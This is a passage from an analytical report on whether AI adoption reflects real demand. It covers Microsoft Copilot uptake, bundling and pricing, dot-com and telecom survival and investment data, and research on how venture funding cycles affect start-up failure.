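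An employer can also buy seats that its employees don't use. Windows Latest's *Copilot is everywhere in Windows 11, but almost nobody is paying* (2026) cites an industry report that only 20% to 30% of people with a paid seat opened Copilot in a given week. But Microsoft (2026) told investors that same month that average weekly engagement was "on par with Outlook and Teams," programs that many office workers keep open all day.

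Both could be true if Microsoft's average covers only people who use Copilot, but the company did not explain how it measures engagement. The industry figures may also have been out of date, because use was growing quickly. Millward reported that daily users rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter of 2026 and more than fivefold in a year. Microsoft did not give the number of daily users, so even a fivefold increase could leave most seats unused on a typical day.

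Some of Copilot's biggest buyers have no share price, so they can't have bought it to please the stock market. NHS England, the public health service, is giving it to 505,000 staff. Among accounting firms owned by their partners, EY is buying software that includes it for 400,000 employees, and KPMG is extending it across a workforce of 276,000. These buyers may have wanted to save time, as NHS England's trial suggested they would, or to avoid looking outdated. The accounting firms also advise clients on AI, so they have a reason to be seen using it.

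### When people pay for what they use

Like Anthropic's sales by the token, payments for actual use are better evidence of demand than sales of seats. Microsoft began charging by use for GitHub Copilot, its assistant for programmers, in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft then reported that the assistant's revenue "accelerated over 60% quarter-over-quarter," and in the next quarter programmers more than doubled their use of credits for features that let AI carry out whole tasks.

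Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, expects office workers to take up paying by use more slowly than programmers did, although the number of customers paying this way for the office version of Copilot grew by more than 75% in the third quarter. Her forecast fits the idea that demand for AI depends on the job. A programmer can run the AI's code and see within minutes whether it works, while a manager may find it hard to tell whether an AI summary of a meeting was useful.

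Microsoft's future usage figures will be harder to interpret because some of the growth after December 1, 2026 will come from customers who never chose usage-based billing. On that date, Microsoft began turning it on automatically for small and medium-sized businesses that have Copilot. A business can set its spending limit to zero, but if it does nothing, each employee can use up to 4,000 credits a month.

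### AI that customers did not ask for

Bundling makes it even harder to tell what customers want. A company that sells AI together with something its customers need can raise the price of the bundle and count every buyer as an AI customer. Windows Latest complained that Microsoft had just raised prices for its business customers and included more AI "whether they asked for it or not." Microsoft's E7 package, at $99 per person per month, combines Copilot with security software and tools for managing AI agents. Microsoft has sold millions of E7 seats, but some buyers may have mainly wanted the security software.

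Microsoft added Copilot to its household subscriptions in Australia and raised the yearly price of the personal plan from 109 to 159 Australian dollars. In October 2025 the country's competition regulator sued, alleging that Microsoft had led about 2.7 million customers to believe they had to accept the increase or cancel. A cheaper plan without Copilot existed, but according to the regulator, customers learned of it only if they started to cancel. If Microsoft had expected most households to choose the version with AI at the higher price, it would have had little reason to hide the cheaper plan.

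Customers have also resisted AI features openly. In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, which takes frequent pictures of a computer's screen so that the owner can search for anything seen earlier. Security experts warned that a thief could search the pictures too. Microsoft delayed the feature for almost a year and turned it off by default. The objection was to the risk rather than to AI itself, but customers evidently hadn't asked for the feature.

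Companies in every industry misjudge their customers, and they often have to release a new kind of product to find out whether anyone wants it, so a failed feature doesn't prove that a company built it for investors. Continued spending on a feature after customers have ignored it is better evidence of a motive other than meeting customer demand.

### What executives say about their reasons

Executives rarely admit to adding a feature to please investors, and on earnings calls they are speaking to investors. IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls* reports an analysis in which 95% of AI-related sentences indicated that productivity was rising. Chief information officers, who have to install the technology, were less positive. In a survey of them by the technology service provider Logicalis, 94% said that their organization's appetite for AI had grown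 in the past year, but 51% thought it was adopting AI too fast, and 55% were not confident that it had a clear plan for the next two or three years.

Those answers suggest much of the pressure comes from outside the technology department. It could come from employees who like chatbots, a board worried about competitors, or a chief executive concerned about the share price, but the survey doesn't distinguish between these sources. A technology chief responsible for security might also call a sensible pace too fast.

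Resume.org asked 1,000 American hiring managers about layoffs and hiring freezes, and 59% said they emphasize AI in their explanations because it "plays better with stakeholders than citing financial constraints," according to The Daily Upside's *With AI Washing, C-Suite Lets Tech Take the Credit and the Blame*. Stakeholders include employees and customers as well as investors. The survey was about jobs, not products, but if most managers will credit AI with a decision they made for other reasons, their public explanations for adding AI to a product deserve some suspicion too.

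### When rivals force the change

Competition can push every company to add AI even if most customers don't care about it and no company profits from it. Suppose two software companies each earn $100 million a year from a million customers, and adding AI would cost either one $5 million a year. Nine in ten customers are indifferent to AI, but one in ten would switch if the other company offered it and theirs didn't. A company that went without AI while its competitor added it would save $5 million a year but lose $10 million, so both add it, and each ends up with the same customers and $5 million a year less.

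| | Profit of company A | Profit of company B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither adds AI | $100 million | $100 million |
| Only A adds AI | $105 million | $90 million |
| Both add AI | $95 million | $95 million |

Each company does better by adding AI, whatever the other does, so both add it. No customers switch, and each company ends up $5 million worse off. Investors play no part in this example. Only a tenth of customers wanted the feature, and they get it for free.

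Google used to charge businesses $20 or more per person per month to add its Gemini assistant to its office programs. In January 2025, it included Gemini in its business plans and raised their prices by about $2. Microsoft still charges separately for Copilot but offers large discounts. Google may have cut its price to take customers from Microsoft, or because few businesses had been willing to pay $20. The price is therefore a poor measure of how useful customers find the assistant, since competition can make even a very useful feature cheap.

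Researchers could separate these motives better by comparing companies that differ in only one of them. Private companies have no daily share price to support, so if they add AI as quickly as listed competitors do, the stock market is probably not the main reason. Researchers would have to leave venture-backed companies out of this comparison, because those companies need to impress investors at every funding round. If companies tend to add AI soon after a close rival does, and companies without close rivals wait longer, competition probably matters more.

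## What happened to internet companies after the dot-com crash

In 1999 a company could sharply raise its share price by adding ".com" to its name. Two years later, investors had almost stopped funding internet companies. About half of the internet companies in the best available sample were still operating in 2004, though many people remember the crash as the end of nearly all of them and might expect an AI crash to do the same. Investors did much worse, losing money even on networks that customers used more every year.

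### The boom and bust in numbers

The Nasdaq, a stock index with many technology companies, fell 77% in two and a half years. Goldfarb and colleagues put the loss in market value at $4.4 trillion. Funding for new internet companies fell by an even larger percentage.

| Measure | Boom | Bust |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq index | 5,132 (March 10, 2000) | 1,185 (September 23, 2002) |
| Venture-backed internet companies going public | 44 (third quarter of 1999) | None (fourth quarter of 2000) |
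| New commitments to internet venture funds | $15.1 billion (fourth quarter of 1999) | $283 million (third quarter of 2001) |
| Internet companies receiving venture money | 490 (first quarter of 2000) | About 50 (second quarter of 2002) |

Funding continued for a time after share prices fell. In the second and third quarters of 2000, 27 venture-backed internet companies went public, and venture funds raised $16.5 billion. The recovery was slow. Ten venture-backed internet companies went public in the last quarter of 2004, the most in any quarter since the third quarter of 2000.

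### Why people think nearly all dot-coms died

Most people guess that around 90% of dot-coms failed, according to an informal survey described in *Lessons of the Last Bubble*, a strategy+business article by Goldfarb, Kirsch and business professor Tim Laseter. The article attributes this guess to memories of spectacular bankruptcies, such as those of the online grocer Webvan and the toy seller eToys. More than 100,000 dot-com employees lost their jobs between October 2000 and July 2001.

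The closures counted at the time were a small share of the industry. The research firm Webmergers had recorded at least 862 failures by mid-2002, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dotcom failure rates fall 73% in 2002*. Webmergers also estimated that close to 10,000 internet companies still existed during the shakeout, as reported in E-Commerce Times' *Dot-Com Closures Reach Fever Pitch*. That would put the failures at roughly 9%. *Industry Emergence*, a 2007 conference proposal by Haigh and Kirsch, cites a later estimate by Kirsch and Goldfarb that 50,000 internet ventures were created from 1994 to 2001, which would put the failures at less than 2%.

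Both percentages are too low, because Webmergers followed companies that had raised substantial money, Pew Research Center explained, and small companies often close without anyone reporting it. The data company VentureOne found a higher rate among venture-backed companies alone, with 22% of the 1,842 that first received venture money in 1999 already out of business, Datamation reported. That was an early count, and VentureOne expected many more closures.

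### The sample behind the 48% figure

Goldfarb and colleagues found that 376 of 788 internet businesses, or 48%, were still operating in 2004. They drew their sample from 1,142 business proposals sent to a $75 million venture fund in the northeastern United States. Picking companies because they were famous, successful or bankrupt would have made the survival rate unreliable. Of the proposals, 1,003 described businesses that would earn money through the internet. The survival rate excludes about 205 of these that never launched and ten with incomplete records. The remaining 788 had all built a website and offered a product or service for sale.

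The companies in the sample had all asked one fund for money, but only 14% ever received venture capital from anyone. Another 27% had other private investors, such as wealthy individuals, and 59% had no private investors. Most had never depended on venture capital, which helps explain how so many survived when venture funding collapsed. Some accounts describe the sample incorrectly, including VentureBeat's, which called it a random sample of dot-coms that had received venture capital in 1999.

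The sample comes from one fund's mail, so it may not represent the whole industry. To check, Goldfarb and colleagues compared its venture-backed companies with venture-backed technology companies nationwide. The two groups were similar in most respects, though there were some signs that the sample contained weaker companies, which would make the 48% figure too low. The comparison reveals little about companies that never sought venture capital, which the sample leaves out.

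### What counted as survival

Goldfarb and colleagues counted a company as a survivor if the service in its proposal was still available in 2004, from the company or its buyer. They used old copies of its website in the Internet Archive to find out when it had closed. If a website still worked but had not changed for years, they counted the company as closed from the date of the last change. They also counted 63 companies as closed because they could not view the current or archived website. If all 63 had survived, the survival rate would be about 56%.

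Goldfarb and colleagues counted acquired companies as survivors, which raises the survival rate. Other companies had bought 57 of the survivors, and a buyer may be paying for a success or picking up a failing business cheaply. The researchers excluded companies that found a buyer only after going bankrupt, but they could not judge the health of the others because every announcement described the sale as good news.

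A sale in those years was probably a poor outcome for many internet companies. In 2002, 1,087 internet companies were acquired, many of them in financial distress, according to Information Age's *Internet tech companies begin to show their worth* (2003). Buyers paid $23.3 billion in total, compared with $78 billion for 1,283 companies in 2001, so the average price fell by nearly two-thirds in a year.

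The next table shows how much the survival rate depends on these choices. The top row is a published result, and the others are calculations from the same data.

| How to count | Survivors | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that launched, with acquisitions as survivals | 376 of 788 | 48% |
| The same companies, with acquisitions as closures | 319 of 788 | 40% |
| Adding the 205 that never launched, with acquisitions as survivals | 376 of 993 | 38% |
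| Adding the 205 that never launched, with acquisitions as closures | 319 of 993 | 32% |

The 48% figure is best for comparisons with other industries, because studies of those industries also leave out companies that never got past the planning stage. The 38% figure is more relevant to an investor reading business plans. Even the strictest count gives about three times as many survivors as the popular guess of 10%.

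*Lessons of the Last Bubble* also describes a study with a similar finding. Of nearly 2,000 online marketplaces for trade between businesses, 55% remained active for at least two years after the Nasdaq hit bottom in September 2002.

### Companies kept closing after the headlines stopped

The Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Research Sheds New Light on Dot-com Bust* (2006) called the 48% a five-year survival rate, but the companies had launched in different years, and many were only four years old in 2004. After adjusting for age, Goldfarb and colleagues estimated that 47% of companies closed within five years, so 53% survived that long.

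| Year | Closures in the sample | Share of operating companies that closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 3 | 1% |
| 2000 | 42 | 6% |
| 2001 | 112 | 15% |
| 2002 | 93 | 15% |
| 2003 | 70 | 13% |
| 2004 | 91 | 19% |

The highest closure rate came in 2004, four years after the Nasdaq's peak. But Webmergers counted 73% fewer closures in the first half of 2002 than in the first half of 2001. The two sources probably differ because large, well-funded companies went bankrupt early and publicly, while small ones closed over several years as they ran out of money or their owners gave up.

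A survival rate means little without a date, because more companies close over time. If the original 788 had kept closing at 14% a year, the average for 2000 to 2004, about 22% would have remained by the end of 2009. This is only an illustration, since older companies often close at lower rates.

Companies that launched near the peak did worst. By the end of 2004, 65% of those started in 2000 were gone, compared with 35% of those started before 1997, even though the older companies had had more time to fail.

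### Comparison with older industries

New industries usually lose many of their early companies. Goldfarb and colleagues compared their sample with four industries that the economist Kenneth Simons had studied.

| Industry | Period | Share of companies leaving each year |
|---|---|---|
| Internet companies | 2000–2004 | 14% |
| Cars | 1900–1909 | 15% |
| Cars, during the shakeout | 1910–1911 | 21% |
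| Tires | 1905–1920 | 10% |
| Tires, during the shakeout | 1921 | 30% |
| Televisions | 1950–1952 | 15% |
| Penicillin | 1943–1954 | 5.6% |

The years 2000 to 2004 were the internet industry's shakeout, so it is fairer to compare them with the shakeouts in cars and tires than with calmer years. Internet companies did better in their shakeout than car and tire makers did in theirs. A typical dot-com was in no more danger after the crash than a typical car maker was in the ordinary years before 1910.

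Counting acquisitions as closures would raise the internet closure rate to about 16%, but including more new companies would partly offset that increase. The internet sample contains almost no companies that launched after 2001, while the figures for older industries include new companies throughout. Companies rarely close in their first year (only 3% of the dot-coms did), so a steady supply of new ones lowers an industry's closure rate. In the television industry, leaving out companies that entered after the shakeout would have at least doubled the measured rate.

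The dot-coms failed more often than new companies in established manufacturing, about two-thirds of which last five years, but less often than independent restaurants. According to *Lessons of the Last Bubble*, about 75% of the dot-coms survived for three years, compared with only 39% of restaurants in the late 1990s.

Goldfarb and colleagues think survival was high partly because well-funded leaders had scared off other founders. After the crash, new founders could not raise money, so the survivors had fewer rivals. The explanation is plausible, but there is no record of founders who decided not to start a company, and Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that the survival rate is the only evidence for it.

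### Investors' money did not keep companies alive

In the sample, companies with private investors did not survive more often than companies without them, even though investors try to choose the best companies and provide advice as well as money.

| Private investment received | Companies | Still operating in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 478 | 47% |
| $8,200 to $1.1 million | 110 | 41% |
| $1.2 million to $9.2 million | 121 | 43% |
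| $9.4 million to $25 million | 39 | 49% |
| $25.2 million to $263.7 million | 40 | 67% |

After adjusting for launch date and type of business, Goldfarb and colleagues found no reliable connection between survival and either the presence of private investors or the amount they invested. The 67% in the last row doesn't establish that raising a lot of money helped, because few companies that launched after 2000 raised that much, and older companies survived more often whatever their funding.

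They did not rule out a connection between venture capital and survival, however. They estimated that venture capital cut a company's risk of closing in any year by 23%, but the uncertainty was large because only 113 companies in the table had venture backing. Judging by the statistics they report, the true effect could range from halving the risk to raising it by nearly a fifth.

Investors may also close companies that their founders would have kept open. A small online shop can earn its owner a living and still be worthless to a fund that needs to sell its shares for millions. If funds close such businesses while founders without investors keep theirs open, survival rates will understate how well the funds chose companies.

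Goldfarb and colleagues put most of the blame on Get Big Fast, a strategy that investors' money usually paid for. Webvan is an example of how the strategy could ruin a company with a reasonable idea. In the first half of 1999, Webvan had sales of $395,000 and lost $35.1 million. It still signed a $1 billion contract for 26 automated warehouses, each able to sell as much as 18 grocery stores. It built three, used only 30% to 40% of their capacity, and went bankrupt in 2001.

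FreshDirect later delivered groceries in New York from a single center in Queens. By 2006 it had 250,000 customers and estimated sales of $150 million a year, and it had recently become profitable. Customers evidently wanted to buy groceries online, but too few did so soon enough to fill Webvan's warehouses.

### Survival did not mean a profit for investors

A company can survive without giving its investors a return. In the sample, the 138 companies that raised the most money had received at least $3 million each and $2.92 billion in total. Exactly half had closed by 2004. Only 17 had gone public or otherwise given investors a chance to cash out, at an average of $72.6 million, or about $1.2 billion in total. The other 52 were still private, and nobody knew what they were worth.

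Goldfarb and colleagues estimated a return of −44.5% a year on the 86 companies with known outcomes, a rate that would turn $100 into about $31 in two years. If each of the 52 private companies had later brought in the same average amount as the 17, the return on all 138 would have been 11.1% a year. Goldfarb and colleagues considered that optimistic, and it is still far below the returns that earlier research found for venture investments.

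Investors who started early did much better. *Net value* (Hendershott, 2004) studied more than 435 venture-backed internet companies. According to a summary by Goldfarb and colleagues, $1 of venture capital invested between 1995 and 2000 was worth $1.80 at the end of 2001, after most of the crash. But almost all of the gain came from investments in a handful of companies between 1995 and 1997.

Such an average can be misleading. Suppose a fund puts $10 into each of ten companies. One stake grows to $160, and the other nine are worth $20 in total, so the fund has turned $100 into $180. A second fund that bought the same nine companies but not the winner has turned $90 into $20. An investor who joined the boom in 1999 was much more likely to end up like the second fund, because the shares that produced most of the gains had become expensive by then.

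Investors in one fund-of-funds from the end of the boom had still not recovered their money a decade later. The fund, which invested in other funds instead of directly in companies, committed money to 45 funds, most of them venture funds, between 1999 and 2001. By the end of 2011, it had returned less than 66 cents of each dollar its investors had paid in, according to Fortune's *Exclusive returns for brand name VC funds* (2012), though it still held some investments.

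Harris, Jenkinson and Kaplan (2014) found the same change in a much larger set of funds. *Private Equity Performance* covers nearly 1,400 American venture and buyout funds. The venture funds beat the stock market in the 1990s and trailed it in the 2000s.

### Telecom networks and the cost of overbuilding

Webvan had too few customers, but telecom companies lost fortunes even though their traffic was growing quickly. The telecom companies are therefore the closest precedent for AI data centers, whose owners could also lose money in a growing market.

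In *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko estimated how American long-distance networks were used at the end of 1997 and how fast each use was growing. The last column below extends his estimates by four years at those growth rates.

| Use | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Yearly growth | Size after four years (1997 total = 100) |
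|---|---|---|---|
| Voice calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Private lines and other business data networks | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| All uses | 100% | | 399 |

Total demand should therefore have grown about fourfold by the end of 2001, which matches Odlyzko's estimate of the actual growth. Over the same four years, companies laid enough cable to increase the miles of fiber fivefold. Engineers also learned to send about 100 times as much data through each fiber by using many colors of light at once. Together, these changes multiplied potential capacity by about 500. A network that was full in 1997 would have been less than 1% full four years later if its owner had installed the new equipment on every fiber.

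Network builders had expected far more traffic. An executive at UUNET, a large internet carrier, said in September 2000 that internet use had doubled every three months for five years. Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, found that traffic was doubling only about once a year, which was still unprecedented. Over four years, traffic that doubles annually grows 16-fold, compared with about 65,000-fold if it doubles every three months.

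If the faster rate had been right, total demand would have grown more than 6,000-fold, so even 500 times the capacity would have been too little. The builders' conclusion followed from their forecast, but the forecast was wrong. Odlyzko blames willful ignorance of data that already existed. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, are more forgiving because new technology and regulation had made the industry's future highly uncertain. That uncertainty can excuse a bad forecast, but it doesn't excuse a false claim about traffic in the previous five years.

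The global telecom industry built up more than $1 trillion of debt, and its shares lost $4 trillion in value, according to Noam (2006). This loss overlaps with the $4.4 trillion given earlier because some of those shares traded on the Nasdaq. Network companies then halved their capital spending, and the makers of their equipment collapsed.

Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, went bankrupt in 2002 even though it had forecast traffic growth correctly. It had planned for traffic to double about once a year, which it did, but it had also assumed that competitors would struggle to get the special fiber, ships and permits they needed. Many got them, drawn in by much higher growth figures. An AI company that predicts its customers' demand correctly could fail in the same way if its rivals build far too much.

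One transatlantic cable that cost $850 million to build later sold for $18 million. It cost about $10 million a year to run, so the new owner could profit at prices that would never have repaid the original investors.

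## Whether the funding climate predicts which start-ups survive

In the dot-com sample, companies with investors survived no more often than companies without them, but companies that launched near the peak of the boom closed much sooner than older ones. The timing of funding seems to matter, which is a separate question from whether funding itself helps a company survive. Over two decades, American start-ups that raised their first venture money in a hot market went bankrupt far more often than start-ups that raised it in a quiet one. They were probably riskier rather than simply worse, and some also ran short of money after the market cooled.

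### Start-ups from busy and quiet markets

In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) followed 12,285 American start-ups that first raised venture money between 1985 and 2004. By the end of 2010, 27% had gone bankrupt and 11% had gone public. The rest had found a buyer or were still private. To measure how hot the market was, they counted the start-ups that raised their first venture money in each quarter. This table compares quarters that were busier or quieter than usual for their period.

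| | Busier quarters | Quieter quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups raising their first money, per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Average first round | $5.9 million | $4.3 million |
| Share that went bankrupt | 32% | 18% |
| Share that went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at listing | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents from the first three years | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent | 8.4 | 5.5 |

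(The last three rows cover only companies that went public.)

Some of these gaps could come from differences in industry, location or the size of the first round. After adjusting for these, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that the chance of failure rose from 20% for companies from a quarter at the 25th percentile of activity to 35% for those from a quarter at the 75th. Companies from the busier quarter that went public were worth about $54 million more on the day they listed. The comparison is between companies that listed in the same year, so a generally high stock market can't explain the difference.

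Much of the estimated effect on failure comes from the dot-com boom. Excluding start-ups that first raised money from 1998 to 2000 cuts it by more than half, so the same move from a quiet to a busy quarter would add about 6 percentage points to the failure rate instead of 15. The effect on value at listing hardly changes.

### Riskier companies or worse ones

The size of the successes can help show whether investors were bold or careless. Suppose that in a quiet market, ten start-ups produce two failures and eight companies worth $50 million each. If investors become careless, the next ten might produce four failures and six companies worth $40 million each. If investors become bolder, the next ten might also produce four failures, but six companies worth $80 million each.

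The American data look more like the bold case. Start-ups funded in busy quarters failed more often, but those that went public were worth more, and other inventors cited their patents more often.

However, a crash could produce much the same pattern even if investors had not changed how they chose companies. Cold markets often follow hot ones, and only the strongest companies can raise more money in them. The survivors would then be unusually valuable because the crash had removed the weaker companies. But start-ups that raised their first money in busy quarters were younger when they did so, and a later crash could not have caused that. Investors were evidently backing companies at an earlier stage, though a crash may still account for part of the difference in value.

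Inexperienced investors who rush into a boom were not the main cause of the extra failures. When Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared each investor's choices in busy quarters with the same investor's choices in quiet ones, the gap in failure rates barely changed.

Investors' experience mattered much more for the successes. When investors had made at least five investments in the previous two years, the companies they backed in busy quarters were worth considerably more if they went public. For less experienced investors, the gain was small and could have been due to chance. Together with their additional failures, this is what one would expect if they had simply backed worse companies.

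### Whether plentiful money makes investors bolder

A new technology such as the web attracts investors and is also risky, so it could cause both the hot market and the failures. To isolate the effect of funding, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf needed an instrument, something that changes the amount of venture capital but has no other connection with how start-ups turn out. They used the amount raised by leveraged buyout funds, which borrow heavily to buy established companies.

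Pension funds and endowments often decide how much to put into private equity as a whole, including buyout and venture funds. When they increase that amount, venture funds tend to receive more money even if the available start-ups are no better. Venture funds take one to three years to invest what they raise, so Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at buyout funds that had finished raising money five to eight quarters earlier.

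When venture activity rose for this reason, start-ups were again more likely to fail. This effect was slightly larger than in the original estimate, and the effect on value at listing was more than twice as large. Plentiful money therefore seems to make investors bolder, regardless of the opportunities available.

This conclusion assumes that money raised by buyout funds does not predict how risky new technologies will be a year or two later, or how much risk venture investors will want to take. Nobody can fully test that assumption. Low interest rates could make it false, because they make buyouts cheaper to finance and may also make venture investors more willing to take risks. Twenty years also contain only a few booms, so a coincidence in one could greatly affect the result.

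Even if investors became bolder, they did not necessarily earn more. About 10 in 100 start-ups from busier quarters went public, compared with 13 in 100 from quieter ones. For the ten to be worth as much in total as the thirteen, each would have to be worth 30% more. The $54 million gain is only about 17% of the $311 million average value at listing. The estimate based on buyout funds implies more than 30%, so whether the ten were worth more in total depends on which estimate is right. Both calculations leave out start-ups that other companies bought. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf did not have the data to calculate returns properly, but they suspected that only experienced investors made money from these bolder investments.

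### How a sound company can run out of money

A start-up's chances also depend on the funding market when it needs its next round, a problem known as financing risk. In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model, a sound company can fail to raise that round even though investors always have enough money for every worthwhile project. An investor who expects nobody to fund the following round has good reason not to fund this one. If enough investors think this way, the company goes bankrupt and their pessimism proves correct.

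The risk from a funding downturn grows with the number of rounds a company still needs. Suppose a company needs three more, and each time there is a one-in-five chance that investors are holding back. Its chance of raising all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, even if its product works. If it could raise the whole amount at once, its chance would be 80%, but its investors would lose the option to stop funding it partway.

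Chen (2025), in *Financing Risk and Entrepreneurial Activity*, measured the effect on real companies, using data on 148,880 venture-backed American start-ups from 2000 to 2023. A language model scored newspaper articles for signs that a company might later have trouble raising money. Chen used those scores to train smaller models, which rated 4.1 million articles about roughly half of the start-ups.

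The main results cover companies that had raised money within the previous six quarters and so were unlikely to be short of cash. When the estimated chance of future funding trouble rose by 10 percentage points, these companies' chance of failing in a given quarter rose by 0.55 points, from a usual level of about 0.2%. Over a full year, that would raise the risk from less than 1% to about 3%. The companies also hired more slowly and produced 8% fewer patents.

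According to Chen, a future funding shortage can cause even companies with money in the bank to fail, because their founders become cautious and drop ambitious projects. This makes it harder to reach the valuation they need for the next round.

A company in trouble will get worse press, so Chen used only the changes in funding risk that followed swings in economic uncertainty, such as unstable oil prices or exchange rates. But uncertainty can hurt a start-up in other ways, for example by making customers postpone purchases. Chen adjusted for the state of the economy and checked that the swings did not predict earlier changes in the companies' results. Neither step rules out lost sales, so part of the 0.55 points may be unrelated to investors.

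Plentiful money seems to raise the failure rate of start-ups by encouraging bolder investments. Fear that money will become scarce also seems to raise it, by leaving companies short of funds or making them too cautious. Start-ups that raise their first money late in a boom can suffer from both effects.

### Companies that last raised money in 2021

Companies that raised money in the record year of 2021, shortly before funding collapsed, were in this position. Shares in those that have raised nothing since traded on Forge at a median discount of 59.1% in 2026.

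Selling a company at a discount is a loss for investors, but it doesn't mean the company has closed. Dina gives the example of Brex, a financial technology company that Capital One bought for $5.2 billion, well below its peak valuation. Goldfarb and colleagues would have counted such a company as a survivor if its service remained available.

Shutdowns did rise when these companies would have needed new money. Carta (2023), whose software tracks who owns shares in start-ups, had already counted 543 shutdowns among its customers in 2023 when it published the figure, compared with 467 in all of 2022. Carta had gained customers, but not enough to explain the increase. About half of the companies that closed in 2023 had never raised a venture round, so financing risk can't be the whole explanation.

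Better-funded companies then began to close faster. *Startup Shutdowns Accelerated at the Start of 2024* (Walker, 2024) reports that 61 start-ups that had each raised at least $5 million shut down in January and February 2024, more than in the whole previous quarter.

The timing of closures fits the funding climate. SimpleClosure's *The H1 2026 Shutdown Report* (2026) gives a median of 2.28 years from last funding round to closure among companies that paid SimpleClosure to help them close. A company that last raised money in mid-2021 and took that long would have closed in the fall of 2023. Closures later reached larger companies. In December 2025 SimpleClosure reported 2.5 times as many shutdowns of companies that had reached Series A as a year earlier.

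Many others are still operating. In *Orphaned startups*, Walker (2025) counted 2,052 companies on Carta that had raised a Series A round between 2017 and 2021 and nothing since. He thought they were either profitable and didn't need more money, or "zombies" that survive by cutting costs. A month later, in *When Should Founders Who Have Not Raised Since 2021 Quit* (Walker, 2025), he doubted that many older start-ups in this position had become profitable.

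The failure rate depends heavily on how companies that are still private are classified. In their study of start-ups from 1985 to 2004, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf also tried counting a company as failed if it was still private more than five years after its last venture round. That raised the failure rate from 27% to 55%. By the same rule, nearly every company that last raised money in 2021 and is still private in December 2026 would count as a failure, even if it is profitable.

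The shutdown figures can't show whether the companies of 2021 have failed more often than those of other years, because they don't include the number of companies that raised money in each year. SimpleClosure reports that only 24% of the companies that raised a seed round (an early round, before Series A) of at least $1 million in 2023 had got past that stage, compared with at least 55% in the groups up to 2020. But the 2023 group had had only about three years to do so, and SimpleClosure does not give the age at which it measured the earlier groups.

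If the drop is real, raising money in a cold year did not protect these companies. They had to raise their next round when investors strongly preferred AI. AI companies received more than 60% of the venture money raised by companies on Carta in the first quarter of 2026, according to Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026). Companies selling software subscriptions to businesses were the largest group of SimpleClosure's closures, at 27.3%, and most of them had started before the AI boom. SimpleClosure's chief executive, Dori Yona, said companies that are not "AI-first" were having great difficulty raising money.

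Two companies that raised money in the same month of 2021 can therefore face very different markets in 2026, and the national total for venture funding does not show the difference. An ordinary software company may find it almost impossible to raise money even during the biggest funding boom on record.

Running out of money is also hard to separate from other reasons for closing. Among SimpleClosure's customers that gave a reason, 28.1% cited a lack of capital or cash, and 27.6% cited changed priorities, burnout or a conflict between founders. A founder who sees no chance of raising another round may decide to do something else while the company still has money, and that closure would also be a result of financing risk.

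### Why the dot-com data show no benefit from funding

Goldfarb and colleagues compared companies with and without investors during the same few years and found that funding did not predict survival. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's evidence that funding conditions matter comes from comparing venture-backed companies that started in different years. Both findings can be true, because hot markets can produce riskier companies even if having investors makes little difference to survival within any one year.

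The two studies' findings on the amount of money raised also conflict less than they seem to. In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's data, a start-up whose first round was twice as large was about 2 percentage points less likely to fail. A study of 788 companies, most of them without investors, could easily miss an effect that small.

Goldfarb and colleagues think the Get Big Fast strategy did enough damage to cancel out the advantages of being well funded, including having fewer rivals. That is plausible, but investors may also have been poor judges of internet companies in those years.

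### What predicted survival for individual companies

Information about a company itself gives a better idea of its chances than the funding climate does. *Patents and the survival of Internet-related IPOs* (Wagner and Cockburn, 2010) studied 356 internet and software companies that listed on Nasdaq between February 1998 and August 2001. By March 2005, 37% were still trading and 38% had merged or been bought. Nasdaq had removed the other 25% because they were bankrupt or their share price had stayed below $1.

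The estimates in this table come from the study's 2006 draft. Each compares companies that were alike in the other respects listed and in type of business.

| Difference between two companies | Risk of removal for business failure |
|---|---|
| $10 million more in quarterly sales | 21% lower |
| $10 million more in quarterly operating profit | 4% lower |
| One year older at listing | 6% lower |
| Backed by venture capital | 18% lower, but possibly due to chance |
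| No patent applications | 53% higher |
| $100 million more in assets at listing | 11% higher |
| Nasdaq index 1,000 points higher before listing | 70% higher |

The last row supports the view that hot markets produce more failures, this time among companies going public rather than raising their first funding. Wagner and Cockburn also describe an earlier study by Botman and others of 326 internet companies, in which the survivors tended to have gone public when the index was lower.

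Companies with more assets at listing failed more often, which is surprising because money ought to help a company survive a crash. Wagner and Cockburn suspected that stock market investors in the late 1990s had given the most money to the wrong companies. The result would also fit the damage that the Get Big Fast strategy did to companies such as Webvan.

The evidence on patents is weaker than it first appears. Companies without patent applications were 58% more likely to leave Nasdaq at any given time, but most of those departures were mergers, which can be good for investors. For business failure alone, the 53% figure falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. When Wagner and Cockburn added measures of the number and quality of each company's patents, no patent measure was significantly linked to failure. These measures overlap, which makes the effect of any one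 harder to detect.

Patents may also be a sign of a good company rather than a cause of its survival. A company with skilled engineers is more likely to invent something worth patenting and to have a product that customers want. Patents on business methods, such as Amazon's patent on ordering with one click, made little difference to survival.

Sales are a more convincing predictor because a company that can pay its bills from sales can survive even if investors stop funding its whole industry. Sales figures can mislead, however, when the customers are start-ups that will also run out of money when that funding stops.

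### What a funding cycle can predict

In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's data, the number of start-ups that raised their first money in the same quarter as a given company explains only about 7% of the variation in whether companies failed. Adding industry, period, location, age and details of the first round raises this to 13%. Such figures are usually low when the outcome is either success or failure, but whether a company failed clearly depended mostly on other things.

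Suppose an investor picks one start-up at random from a busy quarter, with a 35% chance of failure, and one from a quiet quarter, with a 20% chance. If their fates are independent, the possible outcomes are:

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| Only the start-up from the busy quarter fails | 28% |
| Only the start-up from the quiet quarter fails | 13% |
| Both survive | 52% |
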